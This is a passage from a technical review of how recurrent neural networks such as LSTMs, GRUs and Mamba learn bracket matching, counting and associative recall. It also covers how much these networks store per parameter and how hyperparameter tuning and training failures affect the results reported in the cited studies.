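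But the LSTM did much worse at depths left out of training. When Sennhauser and Berwick trained a ten-unit LSTM only on strings with odd depths, its error rate at even depths was on average 5.9 times as high. They conclude that LSTMs learn a statistical approximation instead of the rules of the grammar. They argue convincingly that memory was not the obstacle. A stack for these strings takes at most 50 bits, and Collins and colleagues, whom they cite, found that a network can store about one real number per unit.

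### A stack in a recurrent network

Poor results at new depths leave open whether an LSTM can match brackets reliably up to a fixed depth. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) prove in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* that it can do so with few units. They define Dyck-(k,m) as the strings of Dyck-k in which at most m brackets are open at once. This limit makes the task possible with a finite number of states. It also suits natural language, where clauses are rarely nested more than three deep.

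Their LSTM divides its cell into m slots of k units each. A slot holds one bracket in one-hot coding, and the oldest open bracket is in slot 1. The gates do all the work:

- When a bracket opens, the network proposes to write it into every slot, but the input gate is open only at the first empty one. The forget gate is 1 everywhere, so the older brackets stay.
- When a bracket closes, the forget gate is 0 at the newest occupied slot and erases it. Older slots keep their contents.
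- The output gate lets only the newest occupied slot through to the hidden state. The readout therefore sees which bracket may close next, and at the next step the gates can tell where the stack ends.

For the string ( [ ] ), slot 1 stores the round bracket and slot 2 the square one. When the square bracket closes, slot 2 empties and the readout again takes the round bracket as input. At the precision Hewitt and colleagues assume, the gates are exactly 0 or 1, so a bracket can stay in its slot for any number of steps.

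A vanilla RNN has no gates and applies the same matrix W at every step, but opening and closing a bracket require moving the stack in opposite directions. The construction therefore computes both results in separate halves of the state. The current input then adds a large negative number to the wrong half, which sets it to zero. This takes 2mk units instead of mk.

One-hot slots are wasteful when there are many bracket types. A slot could hold a binary code of about log₂ k digits instead, but a linear readout might confuse two codes. If it recognizes 01 by adding up the digits in the places where 01 has a 1, the code 11 gets the same score. Hewitt and colleagues store each code together with its opposite, so that 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. The dot product of two such codes is the number of digits on which the original codes agree, which is highest when they are the same. With a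 few more units per slot for numerical reasons, the LSTM needs

3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m

units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The vanilla RNN needs twice as many. With 128 types and a depth of five, the LSTM needs 100 units instead of the 640 for one-hot slots. The simplest general construction, which assigns a separate unit to every possible stack, would need more than 34 billion.

Since the task requires at least m log₂ k bits of memory, any recurrent network with p bits per unit needs at least m log₂ k / p units, however complicated its update. For fixed p, the construction is within a constant factor of this bound, but the constant can be large. In the example, the stack takes 35 bits, which would fit into two 32-bit numbers if the network could pack and unpack them.

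Hewitt and colleagues then trained LSTMs with exactly the number of units given by their formula, on 2 to 128 bracket types and depths of three and five. The test strings were longer than the training strings, up to twice the maximum length, but no deeper. After 20 million training symbols, the error on closing brackets was below 0.01% in every case. With 128 types and a depth of five, there are 34 billion possible full stacks, so training could have included at most one in 1,700 of them. The LSTMs could not have learned each stack separately and must have reused what they learned about parts of stacks.

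These results are compatible with those of Bernardy and of Sennhauser and Berwick. In the construction, each depth has its own slot with its own parameters, whereas Bernardy's built-in stack uses the same parameters at all depths. If training strings are never more than five deep, a sixth slot never has to hold a bracket during training, so backpropagation does not train its parameters to do so. This would explain why LSTMs can succeed on new lengths and new combinations of brackets but fail at new depths, though nobody in these experiments checked whether the trained LSTMs used slots.

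Counting can also help a network match brackets. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, prove that two recurrent layers of the kind used in Mamba can match brackets with the same order of units, m log k, and no stack. The first layer counts how many brackets of any type are open. The second stores, for each depth, the last bracket that opened there. In the string ( [ ] {, the square bracket is the last to open at depth two until the curly one replaces it. The network looks up only the entry for the current depth, which is always the bracket that must close next, so it never has to erase closed brackets. Sarrof and colleagues trained a two-layer Mamba model that was almost perfect on strings of up to 1,400 symbols, with eight bracket types and depths of up to ten.

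Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, tested a far greater increase in length from training to testing. They trained a recurrent network that updates its state five times per symbol on strings of at most 40 symbols, with 30 bracket types and a depth of up to five. At every step, the network had to name the bracket that could close next, or report that none was open. Its accuracy stayed at about 80% on strings of up to 100,000 symbols. Storing the open brackets in a stack takes about 25 bits at any string length, so the errors do not come from having more to store in longer strings.

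Some test strings start with one opening bracket and then repeat a short pair thousands of times, as in [()()(). A network that had forgotten the first bracket could still score 50% on such a string, because half of the answers depend on that bracket and the rest depend only on the latest symbol.

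## How trained networks hold counts

A network can store a count as the value of one unit or as the position of the active unit in a row. With the first method, a size code, the unit holds 3 when three brackets are open, or 0.3 if it counts in steps of 0.1. With the second, a position code, counts from 0 to 5 take six units. One unit is 1, the others are 0, and the position of the 1 gives the count.

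A size code stores the count as the activation of one unit, however high the count goes. A position code stores it by which unit is active, so it needs a unit for every possible value, but it tolerates some errors better. If the state shrinks by 1% at every step, a 5 stored in a size code falls to about 4 after 22 steps. In a position code, the active unit's value shrinks too, but it is still the largest, so a readout that picks the largest unit still gets 5.

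### A count as a position

Foerster and colleagues found a position code in their input switched affine network, which they designed to be easy to analyze. It has a separate matrix and bias for each input symbol, and no squashing function:

hₜ = W(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ),

where the current symbol xₜ selects the matrix W and the bias b. They trained a network of 35 units on their smaller bracket task, with two bracket types, counts from 0 to 5 and answers due one step late. The readout had to produce 12 numbers, six for each bracket type, with a 1 at the correct count and 0 everywhere else.

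The trained network's raw weights are hard to interpret, but we can change their basis because the network has no squashing function. For any invertible matrix M, Mhₜ carries the same information as hₜ. If we replace each W with MWM⁻¹ and each b with Mb, and adjust the readout to match, every answer stays the same. This would not work with tanh, which acts on each unit separately and so gives different results in different bases. Foerster and colleagues looked for a basis in which most entries of the states and matrices were zero.

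In the basis they found, every state had four 1s. Two marked the current counts, and two marked the counts from the step before, which the readout used. Each 1 sat in its own row of six dimensions, so the four rows took up 24 dimensions. The other 11 had no noticeable effect.

At each step, the network updated the current counts and also copied them into the two readout rows, overwriting their previous contents. An opening square bracket moved the 1 in the square-bracket row up one place and applied the identity matrix to the round-bracket row, which left that row unchanged. A closing square bracket moved the 1 back down.

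If counts only went from 0 to 3, the matrix for an opening bracket would have four rows and columns. Here it acts on a count of 1, with the place for 0 at the top:

```
| 0 0 0 0 |   | 0 |   | 0 |
| 1 0 0 0 |   | 1 |   | 0 |
| 0 1 0 0 | × | 0 | = | 1 |
| 0 0 1 1 |   | 0 |   | 0 |
```

The result is a count of 2, and another opening bracket gives 3. Because the bottom row has two 1s, a count of 3 then stays at 3. If closing brackets have no effect at zero, their matrix is

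```
| 1 1 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 |
| 0 0 0 0 |
```

which takes 2 back to 1. In the trained network, the count stopped at 5 in the same way. The network therefore kept no record of brackets that opened after the fifth.

The task left the network few ways to encode the count. A linear readout can produce a 1 in the right place only if the state already contains the row in some basis. A softmax readout could instead decode a count stored as a magnitude, by giving each answer k the score 2kc − k², which is highest when k equals the count c. But the ceiling would still be a problem, because a linear update that takes 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 also takes 5 to 6. The task did not guarantee that training would come so close to exact shifts, with no second mechanism in the other 11 dimensions.

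*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that the same principle works for any machine with a fixed list of states. Each state gets its own unit, the current state's unit holds a 1, and each symbol's matrix moves that 1 to the next state's unit. When counts change independently, giving each its own row saves units. Two counts from 0 to 5 have 36 combinations, which would take 36 units in a single row but only 12 in two rows.

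### A count as a size

An LSTM can count in a single component of its cell, which follows cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · nₜ. Weiss and colleagues describe gate settings that do this exactly:

| Step | Forget gate f | Input gate i | Proposed content n | Effect on the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening bracket | 1 | 1 | +1 | adds 1 |
| Closing bracket | 1 | 1 | −1 | subtracts 1 |
| Any other symbol | 1 | 0 | any | none |
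| Reset | 0 | 0 | any | returns to 0 |

The string ( a takes the cell to 1, 1, 2 and 1.

All these settings are at the ends of their ranges. A gate computes 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) from a weighted sum u. Its output is 0.99995 at u = 10, and in 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly 1 when u is above about 17. A gate this close to its limit is saturated. Training only has to make u large enough to saturate the gate, so it doesn't need to find a precise value.

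The readout receives oₜ · tanh(cₜ) instead of cₜ. This makes it easy to tell whether the count is zero, but with steps of 1, high counts look almost the same, since tanh(5) is 0.9999 and tanh(6) is 0.99999. An LSTM that has to report counts up to 9 does better with smaller steps. With steps of 0.1, the tanh turns counts of 8 and 9 into 0.66 and 0.72. But a step of 0.1 requires a gate or a proposal well inside its range, and training has to set that value more precisely.

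### Counting at finite precision

Weiss and colleagues conclude from these settings that an LSTM with finite precision can count without a fixed limit. A ReLU network can also do this, using two units per count. One unit adds 1 for every opening bracket, the other adds 1 for every closing bracket, and the difference between them is the count. A GRU or a vanilla RNN with tanh cannot do this, because its units stay between −1 and 1.

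Keeping the steps equal within that range is also hard. If a tanh unit keeps its old value with a weight of 1 and adds 0.01 for each bracket, the squashing takes away more as the value grows, and the unit never gets past about 0.31. A GRU unit at 0.3 can move up by 0.1 if it replaces 14% of its old value with a proposal of 1. At 0.7 it has to replace 33%, and above 0.9 it cannot move up by 0.1. Its gates therefore need precise intermediate values that change with the count. Weiss and colleagues expect such solutions to be hard to find and hard to keep stable.

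An LSTM can use the same gate settings at a count of 10 as at 10,000. However, a 32-bit floating-point cell that counts in ones cannot count past 16,777,216, because adding 1 no longer changes the stored number.

This is consistent with the GRU's success on the bracket task of Collins and colleagues, where it was the easiest one-layer network to train. The theorem is about counts that keep growing, but counts in that task stop at 9. A GRU can store the ten possible values in one unit, spaced 0.2 apart from −0.9 to 0.9, or use a row of ten units.

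### Which bracket languages small LSTMs learned

In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues trained very small networks on strings of 2 to 50 brackets and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. After each bracket, the network had to predict every symbol that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if all the predictions were right. The table gives the median percentage of long strings predicted correctly over ten runs. Shuffle-6 is Shuffle-2 with six bracket types.

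| Language | Units | Vanilla RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 7.2 | 84.4 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 4 | 2.8 | 93.1 | 99.4 |
| Shuffle-6 | 8 | 0.2 | 85.1 | 98.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The LSTMs learned the three languages that require only counting. In further experiments, one unit was enough for Dyck-1 and two for Shuffle-2. On new strings of the training length, the GRUs did almost as well as the LSTMs, with medians of at least 99.8%, so the difference between them appeared only on longer strings.

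In these languages, the network only has to compare each count with zero, which is easier than reporting the count. An opening bracket is always allowed, and a closing bracket is allowed whenever its count is above zero. This suits an LSTM because its output separates zero from all other values.

The failure on Dyck-2 is weak evidence about LSTMs in general. The stack construction by Hewitt and colleagues can hold only two open brackets with four units, and the larger LSTMs they trained matched brackets almost perfectly.

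Suzgun and colleagues also plotted the cell state of an LSTM that had learned Shuffle-6. Six of its eight components each rose and fell with the number of open brackets of a different type, as they would if the network used a size code.

### Small errors that add up

Learned counters are usually inexact. Weiss and colleagues trained networks of ten units to recognize strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to n = 256. Beyond that, it rejected correct strings and accepted strings with one b too many. The GRU already accepted an extra b at n = 39, within the training range.

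Weiss and colleagues attribute the LSTM's errors to gates that are not fully saturated. If the cell's value rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b, it is 1 too high after 100 of each, as if one b were missing.

*Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) proves how exact the weights of a single linear unit must be for it to count brackets. The unit's value h starts at zero. An opening bracket changes it to Uh + a, and a closing bracket changes it to Uh + b. The value must be zero exactly when the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

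The string () leaves Ua + b, which must be zero because the string is balanced, so b = −Ua. The string (()) then leaves U³a − Ua, which must also be zero. Since a cannot be zero, U must be 0, 1 or −1. It cannot be 0, because a single closing bracket would then leave zero and look balanced, and it cannot be −1, because (( would do the same. So U must be exactly 1 and b exactly −a.

Trained units only came close to these values. In one experiment, the unit had to report whether a string contained more opening than closing brackets. It classified every training string correctly, whether trained on strings of two brackets or eight. On strings of 50 brackets, its accuracy was 69% after training on strings of two and 93% after training on strings of eight. Training on short strings does little to correct a small error in U, because the error rarely changes an answer.

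In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained one-unit LSTMs, GRUs and ReLU networks on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 brackets, then tested them on longer strings. The LSTMs were still almost perfect on strings of up to 100 brackets. On strings of 1,000, no LSTM or GRU got any string entirely right, and only one ReLU network did, on 4% of the strings. The first error came on average at bracket 917 for the LSTMs, 872 for the ReLU networks and 473 for the GRUs. The counts had probably gone wrong earlier, since a counting error affects the output only when it changes whether the count appears to be zero.

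The three types of network also failed at different points on a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. Most LSTMs failed shortly before the end, most ReLU networks exactly at the end, and the GRUs soon after the first closing brackets. A forget gate slightly below 1 would explain the LSTMs' errors. At 0.9999, the cell reaches only 488 after 500 opening brackets and returns to zero after 476 closing ones, while 24 brackets are still open. If a ReLU network subtracts slightly less for each closing bracket than it adds for each opening one, its count is still above zero at the end. The GRUs subtracted more for each closing bracket when the count was high.

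The LSTMs could in principle have counted exactly with saturated gates, but El-Naggar and colleagues rarely found any. The loss fell more and more slowly as training continued, and they do not consider longer training a practical remedy.

A change in the training data may work better. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) argue that recurrent models fail on long inputs because training covers only some of the states they can reach. They started training sequences from random states or from the final state of another sequence. After 500 additional training steps, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could handle texts of 128,000. They tested language models, but the method might also help a counter. With a forget gate of 0.9999, each step loses 0.001 at a count of 10 and 0.05 at a count of 500, so starting from high counts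 would increase the training error caused by the leak.

### Older and newer recurrent networks

In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) compared vanilla RNNs and LSTMs with three newer recurrent models: S4, Mamba and RWKV-v6. The newer models update their state linearly, so they can process many steps of a training sequence in parallel.

In one task, the sequence starts with a number and the network counts on from there, so training can include every answer up to 100 with at most 50 symbols to count in any sequence. In another, the network gives the count modulo 10, which returns to 0 after 9. In a third, the sequence contains ten kinds of symbol, and after each symbol the network reports how often that kind has appeared. This resembles bracket counting without closing brackets.

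The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of one-layer networks on sequences longer than those in training, up to twice the training length. Each figure is from the best of five runs.

| Task | Vanilla RNN | LSTM | S4 | Mamba | RWKV-v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting on from a number | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 7.8 | 29.4 |
| Counting modulo 10 | 100 | 100 | 98.3 | 11.5 | 8.2 |
| Separate counts | 94.5 | 100 | 59.3 | 99.8 | 100 |
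| Separate counts modulo 4 | 100 | 100 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 83.1 |

On the first task, Mamba was perfect at the training length, so its 7.8% score reflects failure on longer sequences. With four layers, it reached 97.5% on that task but only 16.6% on counting modulo 10. Chang and Bisk suspect that the linear updates are too inflexible, especially in Mamba and RWKV-v6.

Counting modulo 10 poses a specific problem for some linear updates. A position code can do it if the 1 in the bottom right corner of the shift matrix moves to the top right, so that the highest count leads back to zero. But this matrix rotates the state through a cycle, which a network cannot do if it only multiplies each component by a positive number. *M²RNN* (2026) cites a proof that linear recurrent networks with only positive eigenvalues, which are typical of Mamba, cannot even track whether a count is odd. Mamba could solve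 related tasks once researchers allowed negative eigenvalues.

Chang and Bisk say that the older networks easily learn to count inductively, meaning that they can go on to any number. The networks' perfect scores are not conclusive evidence of this, because the tests stop at twice the training length. The LSTMs of El-Naggar and colleagues were nearly perfect at twice the training length but failed at 20 times.

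*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes the counts of RNNs, LSTMs and state space models (the family that includes S4 and Mamba) as graded states that drift as sequences get longer. This description fits the LSTM results but not all RNNs, since the recurrent network of Foerster and colleagues stores counts as separate positions.

### What opening a network adds to its score

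A unit can follow the count without the network using it. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) tested for this in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* by changing the network's state directly. They trained GRUs and LSTMs to read between 1 and 20 symbols and then produce the same number of response symbols. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely. The researchers copied both units' values from one sequence into another with a different count. If these units held the count, the network should have continued from the copied value, but it did so only 40% of the time.

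Copying only the part of the state along a single direction, fitted for this purpose, worked 83% of the time. The LSTM did hold something close to a size code, but spread it over many units. The plots by Suzgun and colleagues are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. Their one-unit LSTM is a clearer case, because no other unit could have held the count.

Grant and colleagues also found that networks could solve the task in different ways, though all those they examined were more than 99% accurate. When the response symbol differed from the symbols to be counted, a GRU's state moved along a line as the count rose, then back along a parallel line during the response. When the same symbol was used for both, the state jumped back to the start of the parallel line and moved in the same direction as during counting, at a speed that depended on the number.

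How a network stores a sequence can also depend on its size. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), GRUs had to repeat a sequence of tokens. Those with 48 or 64 units stored the tokens at different magnitudes, whereas those with 128 or more used separate directions for each position in the sequence.

How a network stores a count affects where it will fail. A network that stores counts as a row of states ending at 5 fails as soon as a sixth bracket is open, even in a string of six symbols. An LSTM with a forget gate of 0.9999 can hold a count of 6 but loses track of it over hundreds of steps. Both can score 100% on short strings with at most five brackets open at once. El-Naggar and colleagues' LSTMs and GRUs both scored perfectly on strings of up to 50 brackets, but on strings of 1,000 the GRUs made their first error about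 440 brackets earlier than the LSTMs. Knowing the mechanism lets a researcher predict such failures and choose test strings that expose them.

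## Whether a score reflects the state, the parameters or the training

A network may do badly on a probe task because its state is too small, it has too few parameters, or training did not find good weights. Collins and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart. They first made training failures as rare as they could, then varied the size of the networks and checked whether the remaining error depended on the number of parameters or the number of units.

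They mainly used the same automatic tuner as for delayed reconstruction. It searched over hyperparameters, the settings an experimenter chooses before training. Each architecture had between 10 and 27 of them, including the optimization algorithm, the learning rate (the size of the training steps), the scale of the initial weights and, for most architectures, the choice between tanh and ReLU. The tuner chose a set of values, trained a network with them from start to finish and recorded the loss. It then used a statistical model called a Gaussian process, fitted to all the losses so far, to choose the untried set with the largest expected improvement. It repeated this for hundreds to thousands of training runs for each combination of task, architecture, depth and size, which took thousands of years of processor time in total.

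If the best of a thousand runs is still poor, it becomes more likely that the network has too few units or parameters. But Collins and colleagues say they cannot claim to have trained any of the models perfectly.

### How much the parameters can store

To measure what the parameters can hold, they used a fixed set of random binary vectors instead of drawing new inputs every time, as a probe task normally should. They gave each vector a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network to output the label a few steps after receiving the vector. Because the labels are random, there is no rule to learn, and the network can only get them right by storing them in its parameters.

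If the network classifies a share p of b examples correctly, the information it has stored about the labels is

I = b + b (p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)) bits.

Suppose a network with 10,000 parameters learns 50,000 examples and gets 99% of them right. The expression in brackets is then −0.081, so I is about 46,000 bits, or 4.6 bits per parameter. With 100,000 examples and 85% correct, I is only about 39,000 bits, although the network gets more labels right. Guessing would get half of the labels right, so the formula gives zero at p = 0.5.

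The result therefore depends on the number of examples, so the tuner also adjusted that number to maximize I. The best number was only slightly larger than I, which means the best networks had learned nearly all of their labels.

Collins and colleagues found that every architecture stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5. The total number of bits stored grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters over several orders of magnitude. Gates slightly reduced storage per parameter, which was highest in the vanilla RNN, followed by the GRU and then the LSTM. The activation function had a larger effect. The ReLU network with identity initialization stored only about 3.5 bits per parameter, and other architectures fell to about the same level when only their ReLU runs were counted.

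A 32-bit parameter thus stored about 5 bits of the task. This is a lower bound on what the parameters could hold, since better training might store more.

Researchers have since made similar estimates for language models, mostly transformers:

- Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens. They calculated how many bits it would take to write down the sequences with and without the model's predictions, and counted the difference as stored. Their estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter.
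- *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts, such as a country and its capital, even when each parameter has only 8 bits.
- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer that could learn every fact in a random list. On their larger lists, this came to between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

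The experiments differ too much to show that recurrent networks store more per parameter than transformers. A network in the label task only chooses between two answers for each input, whereas one that stores a random sequence chooses among 2,048 tokens at each step. Basareh and colleagues also required perfect recall, and at their largest size 99% of the parameters were in a table with one vector for each word in the vocabulary. Collins and colleagues reported the best of more than a thousand runs.

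Training also affects these estimates. Basareh and colleagues report that networks in the *Physics of Language Models* experiments stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but 1 bit after 100 times. In their own experiments, they showed each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a transformer needed grew roughly as the number of facts to the power of 0.75 when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, but only as the logarithm of the number of facts when they tuned several more settings. Greater numerical precision made little difference. Morris and colleagues measured 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers.

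### Training failures on bracket counting

Collins and colleagues found that architectures differed mostly in how easily they trained. With one layer, every architecture eventually solved the bracket-counting task, so each had enough units and parameters for it. But the vanilla RNN and the ReLU network with identity initialization needed the most tuning and performed worst. As the number of layers rose to eight, only gated networks still solved the task.

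The GRU was the easiest to train with one layer, and the intersection RNN was the easiest with eight. Collins and colleagues designed the intersection RNN with gates both between steps and between layers, so information can also pass up through the layers unchanged. Their other design, the update gate RNN, is a vanilla RNN with a single gate that controls how much of the old state to keep.

Few researchers can carry out thousands of runs, so Collins and colleagues also tried 1,000 random combinations of hyperparameters on networks with 200,000 parameters. The table shows how often training diverged (the loss grew out of control).

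| Architecture | Diverged, 1 layer | Diverged, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| GRU | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| Update gate RNN | 20.2% | 11.5% |
| Vanilla RNN | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| ReLU network with identity initialization | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| Intersection RNN | not applicable | 8.8% |

All the architectures diverged less often with eight layers, even though the task was harder to learn at that depth. Avoiding divergence is not enough, since a run can remain stable and still learn nothing.

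Collins and colleagues then took the best hyperparameters for one-layer networks with 100,000 parameters and repeated the training 100 times, with different initial weights and data. For comparison, a network that ignored its input would have a loss of roughly 18.

| Architecture | Loss found by the tuner | Lowest in 100 repeats | Mean | Highest | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update gate RNN | 0.00010 | 0.00004 | 0.00027 | 0.0061 | 0% |
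| GRU | 0.00028 | 0.00008 | 0.00019 | 0.00055 | 1% |
| ReLU network with identity initialization | 0.00042 | 0.00022 | 0.00050 | 0.00087 | 48% |
| LSTM | 0.00080 | 0.00081 | 0.0020 | 0.0145 | 0% |
| Vanilla RNN | 0.0116 | 0.0141 | 0.082 | 0.294 | 0% |

The ReLU network had a lower best loss than the LSTM, but it diverged in 48 of the 100 repeats, while the LSTM never did. Both results probably arise because the ReLU network starts from the identity matrix. Before any training, it already carries every unit's value forward unchanged, which is what a counter needs. But a ReLU unit has no upper limit, so if training raises a unit's weight on itself from 1 to 1.05, a value held in that unit grows about 5,000-fold over the task's 175 steps.

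Training each network only once might therefore make the ReLU network look either better than the LSTM or useless. Reporting only the best result would also hide how often training fails.

Collins and colleagues saw no serious deviations from the original results in these repeats, which seems too generous for the vanilla RNN. None of its 100 repeats matched the loss the tuner had found, and their mean loss was seven times as high. The tuner had selected the best of many runs, so its result was partly luck. The vanilla RNN still learned to count, since a loss of 0.082 is tiny compared with 18.

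### Comparing networks by parameters or by units

Collins and colleagues compared architectures with the same number of parameters but different numbers of units, because enlarging the state of a one-layer vanilla RNN means adding units, which also adds parameters.

One of their tasks was to predict the next character in text8, a collection of Wikipedia text that uses only 26 letters and the space. With 27 input components, a layer of n units has n² + 28n parameters for each set of weights (one for the new content and one per gate). With at most 100,000 parameters, not counting the readout, this gives:

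| Architecture | Sets of weights | Units | Numbers carried from step to step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 1 | 302 | 302 |
| Update gate RNN | 2 | 210 | 210 |
| GRU | 3 | 169 | 169 |
| LSTM | 4 | 144 | 288 |

When Collins and colleagues plotted text8 losses against the number of parameters, the curves for the different architectures overlapped. If input memory limited performance on text8, the vanilla RNN should have done better than the LSTM. It has about twice as many units for the same number of parameters, so it should remember about twice as much of its input if each unit stores about one number, as the delayed reconstruction task suggests. Collins and colleagues concluded that the need to remember the input "is not a practical bottleneck".

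Gated networks have more parameters per unit, which gave them a misleading advantage when Collins and colleagues plotted the same losses against the number of units. The researchers recommend comparing networks at equal parameter counts, partly because the computation per step is also proportional to the number of parameters.

The comparison between the vanilla RNN and the LSTM is weaker than it looks. The LSTM also carries its cell, so it passes 288 numbers from step to step, almost as many as the vanilla RNN. The GRU is a better test, since it carries little more than half as many numbers as the vanilla RNN and had about the same loss. The larger state may still have helped the vanilla RNN, with the benefit cancelled because that network is harder to train. Collins and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing a task they expected to be easy to train on.

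A more serious problem is that the task required very little memory, so a larger state could hardly have helped. Each training sequence was only 50 characters long, or about eight words. The first 13 steps served to bring the network into a normal state and did not count toward the loss. Fifty random characters contain at most 238 bits, or 1.4 bits for each unit of the GRU in the table, and English text contains considerably less information.

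The same is true of their other tasks. Bracket counting requires about 33 bits to store every possible answer. In another experiment, the networks had to learn a random number for each of a million fixed vectors. The loss again depended on the number of parameters, but the state only had to hold one vector of 50 numbers at a time. The results support the claim that input memory did not limit performance on these tasks, but they provide little evidence about tasks in which a network has to remember thousands of words.

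### Recall from longer texts

Language models have to remember far more than 50 characters. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models, some with attention and others with layers that need less compute, mostly based on convolutions. The second group included the recurrent network RWKV.

Arora and colleagues looked separately at tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier part of the text. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Tim Rice", a model that reads "Tim" again can look up what came next. They counted such pairs only if they were rare in the training data, to exclude those that the parameters might have stored. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the other models.

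These tokens accounted for the whole gap between RWKV and attention. A 169-million-parameter RWKV model had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 5.70 on them, compared with 2.16 for a 125-million-parameter attention model. RWKV was slightly better on all other tokens, at 12.29 against 12.45. Its extra parameters therefore did not make up for its poor recall.

To study recall in isolation, Arora and colleagues designed an artificial task called multi-query associative recall. The network reads a list of key-value pairs, such as A 4 B 3 C 6, and later sees some of the keys again. It must give the matching value after each key, such as 6 after C. The pairs are new in every sequence, so the network has to store them in its state. Attention models with a width of 64 solved the task at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. The other models scored above 90% only if their width was at least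 the sequence length.

This looks like a limit on the state, but a wider network also has more parameters, and Arora and colleagues tried only four learning rates per architecture. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, repeated the task in more than 3,000 runs and found that recurrent models succeed only within a narrow range of learning rates, which the earlier experiment could have missed. With better tuning, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width. Okpekpe and Orvieto consider training the main difference between the two kinds of model, but found that wider recurrent models still performed better.

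Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, report an even clearer training failure in very small networks. Each network had to find one of four key-value pairs after a stretch of distracting symbols. One network scored 2.1%, about what guessing would give. When Boesch and Wee trained the same architecture on short distances first and gradually increased them, it reached 100%, so the state was large enough for four pairs. This method worked in only 7 of 10 repeats, compared with 1 of 10 without it.

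### Changing the state while keeping the parameters fixed

Newer recurrent layers allow a more direct test. They are divided into heads, which work in parallel and each have their own state matrix, so the size of the state depends partly on how the layer is divided. A researcher can therefore change the size of the state without changing the number of parameters, or the other way round.

Lindqvist and Orvieto tested linear attention on the key-value task, keeping the state at 256, 1,024 or 4,096 numbers while varying the total number of parameters from 270,000 to 4.4 million. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, most networks recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, whether they had few parameters or many. This ratio is close to the one for copying. The largest exceptions were narrow networks with the largest state and some unusual arrangements of heads.

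The rule also worked at a much larger scale. Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that a layer with the same state size as those in their language models would have a capacity of about 3,600 pairs with a vocabulary of 32,000. When they trained such layers on lists of 4,096 pairs, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 pairs and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) explains why recall should depend on the state in this way. The simplified Mamba it analyzes stores a pair as linear attention does, by adding the outer product of the key and value vectors to its state. To look up a key, the model multiplies the state by that key's vector. The key vectors have too few dimensions to all be at right angles to each other, so the result is the correct value plus a little of every other stored value.

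The variance of this interference grows with the number of pairs and shrinks as the state gets larger. The correct value also has to score higher than every other value in the vocabulary, and the largest of many random errors grows slowly with their number. Koren and colleagues conclude that the state must grow in proportion to

number of pairs × log(vocabulary size).

They also prove that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor, and their experiments with trained Mamba models agree with the theory. The measurements by Lindqvist and Orvieto fit it too. The formula predicts that each pair needs about 15% more state when the vocabulary grows from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. The measured requirement rose from 32 numbers to 36, or by 13%.

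These tasks are still designed to test recall, whereas Collins and colleagues based their argument on ordinary text. In *StateX*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the state size of language models with 340 million parameters, all trained on the same amount of text. The models used gated linear attention, in which merging heads enlarges the state without adding parameters.

| Heads | Relative size of the state | Recall score | Training loss |
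|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 15.4 | 2.883 |
| 8 | 2 | 21.8 | 2.798 |
| 4 | 4 | 24.0 | 2.762 |
| 1 | 16 | 26.0 | 2.722 |

With the same number of parameters, models with a larger state had better recall and a lower loss on ordinary text. Collins and colleagues looked for this advantage and did not find it. The number of heads also affects how a layer computes its output, so the size of the state may not explain the whole difference. But this result is the most direct evidence here against a general claim that input memory does not limit recurrent networks.

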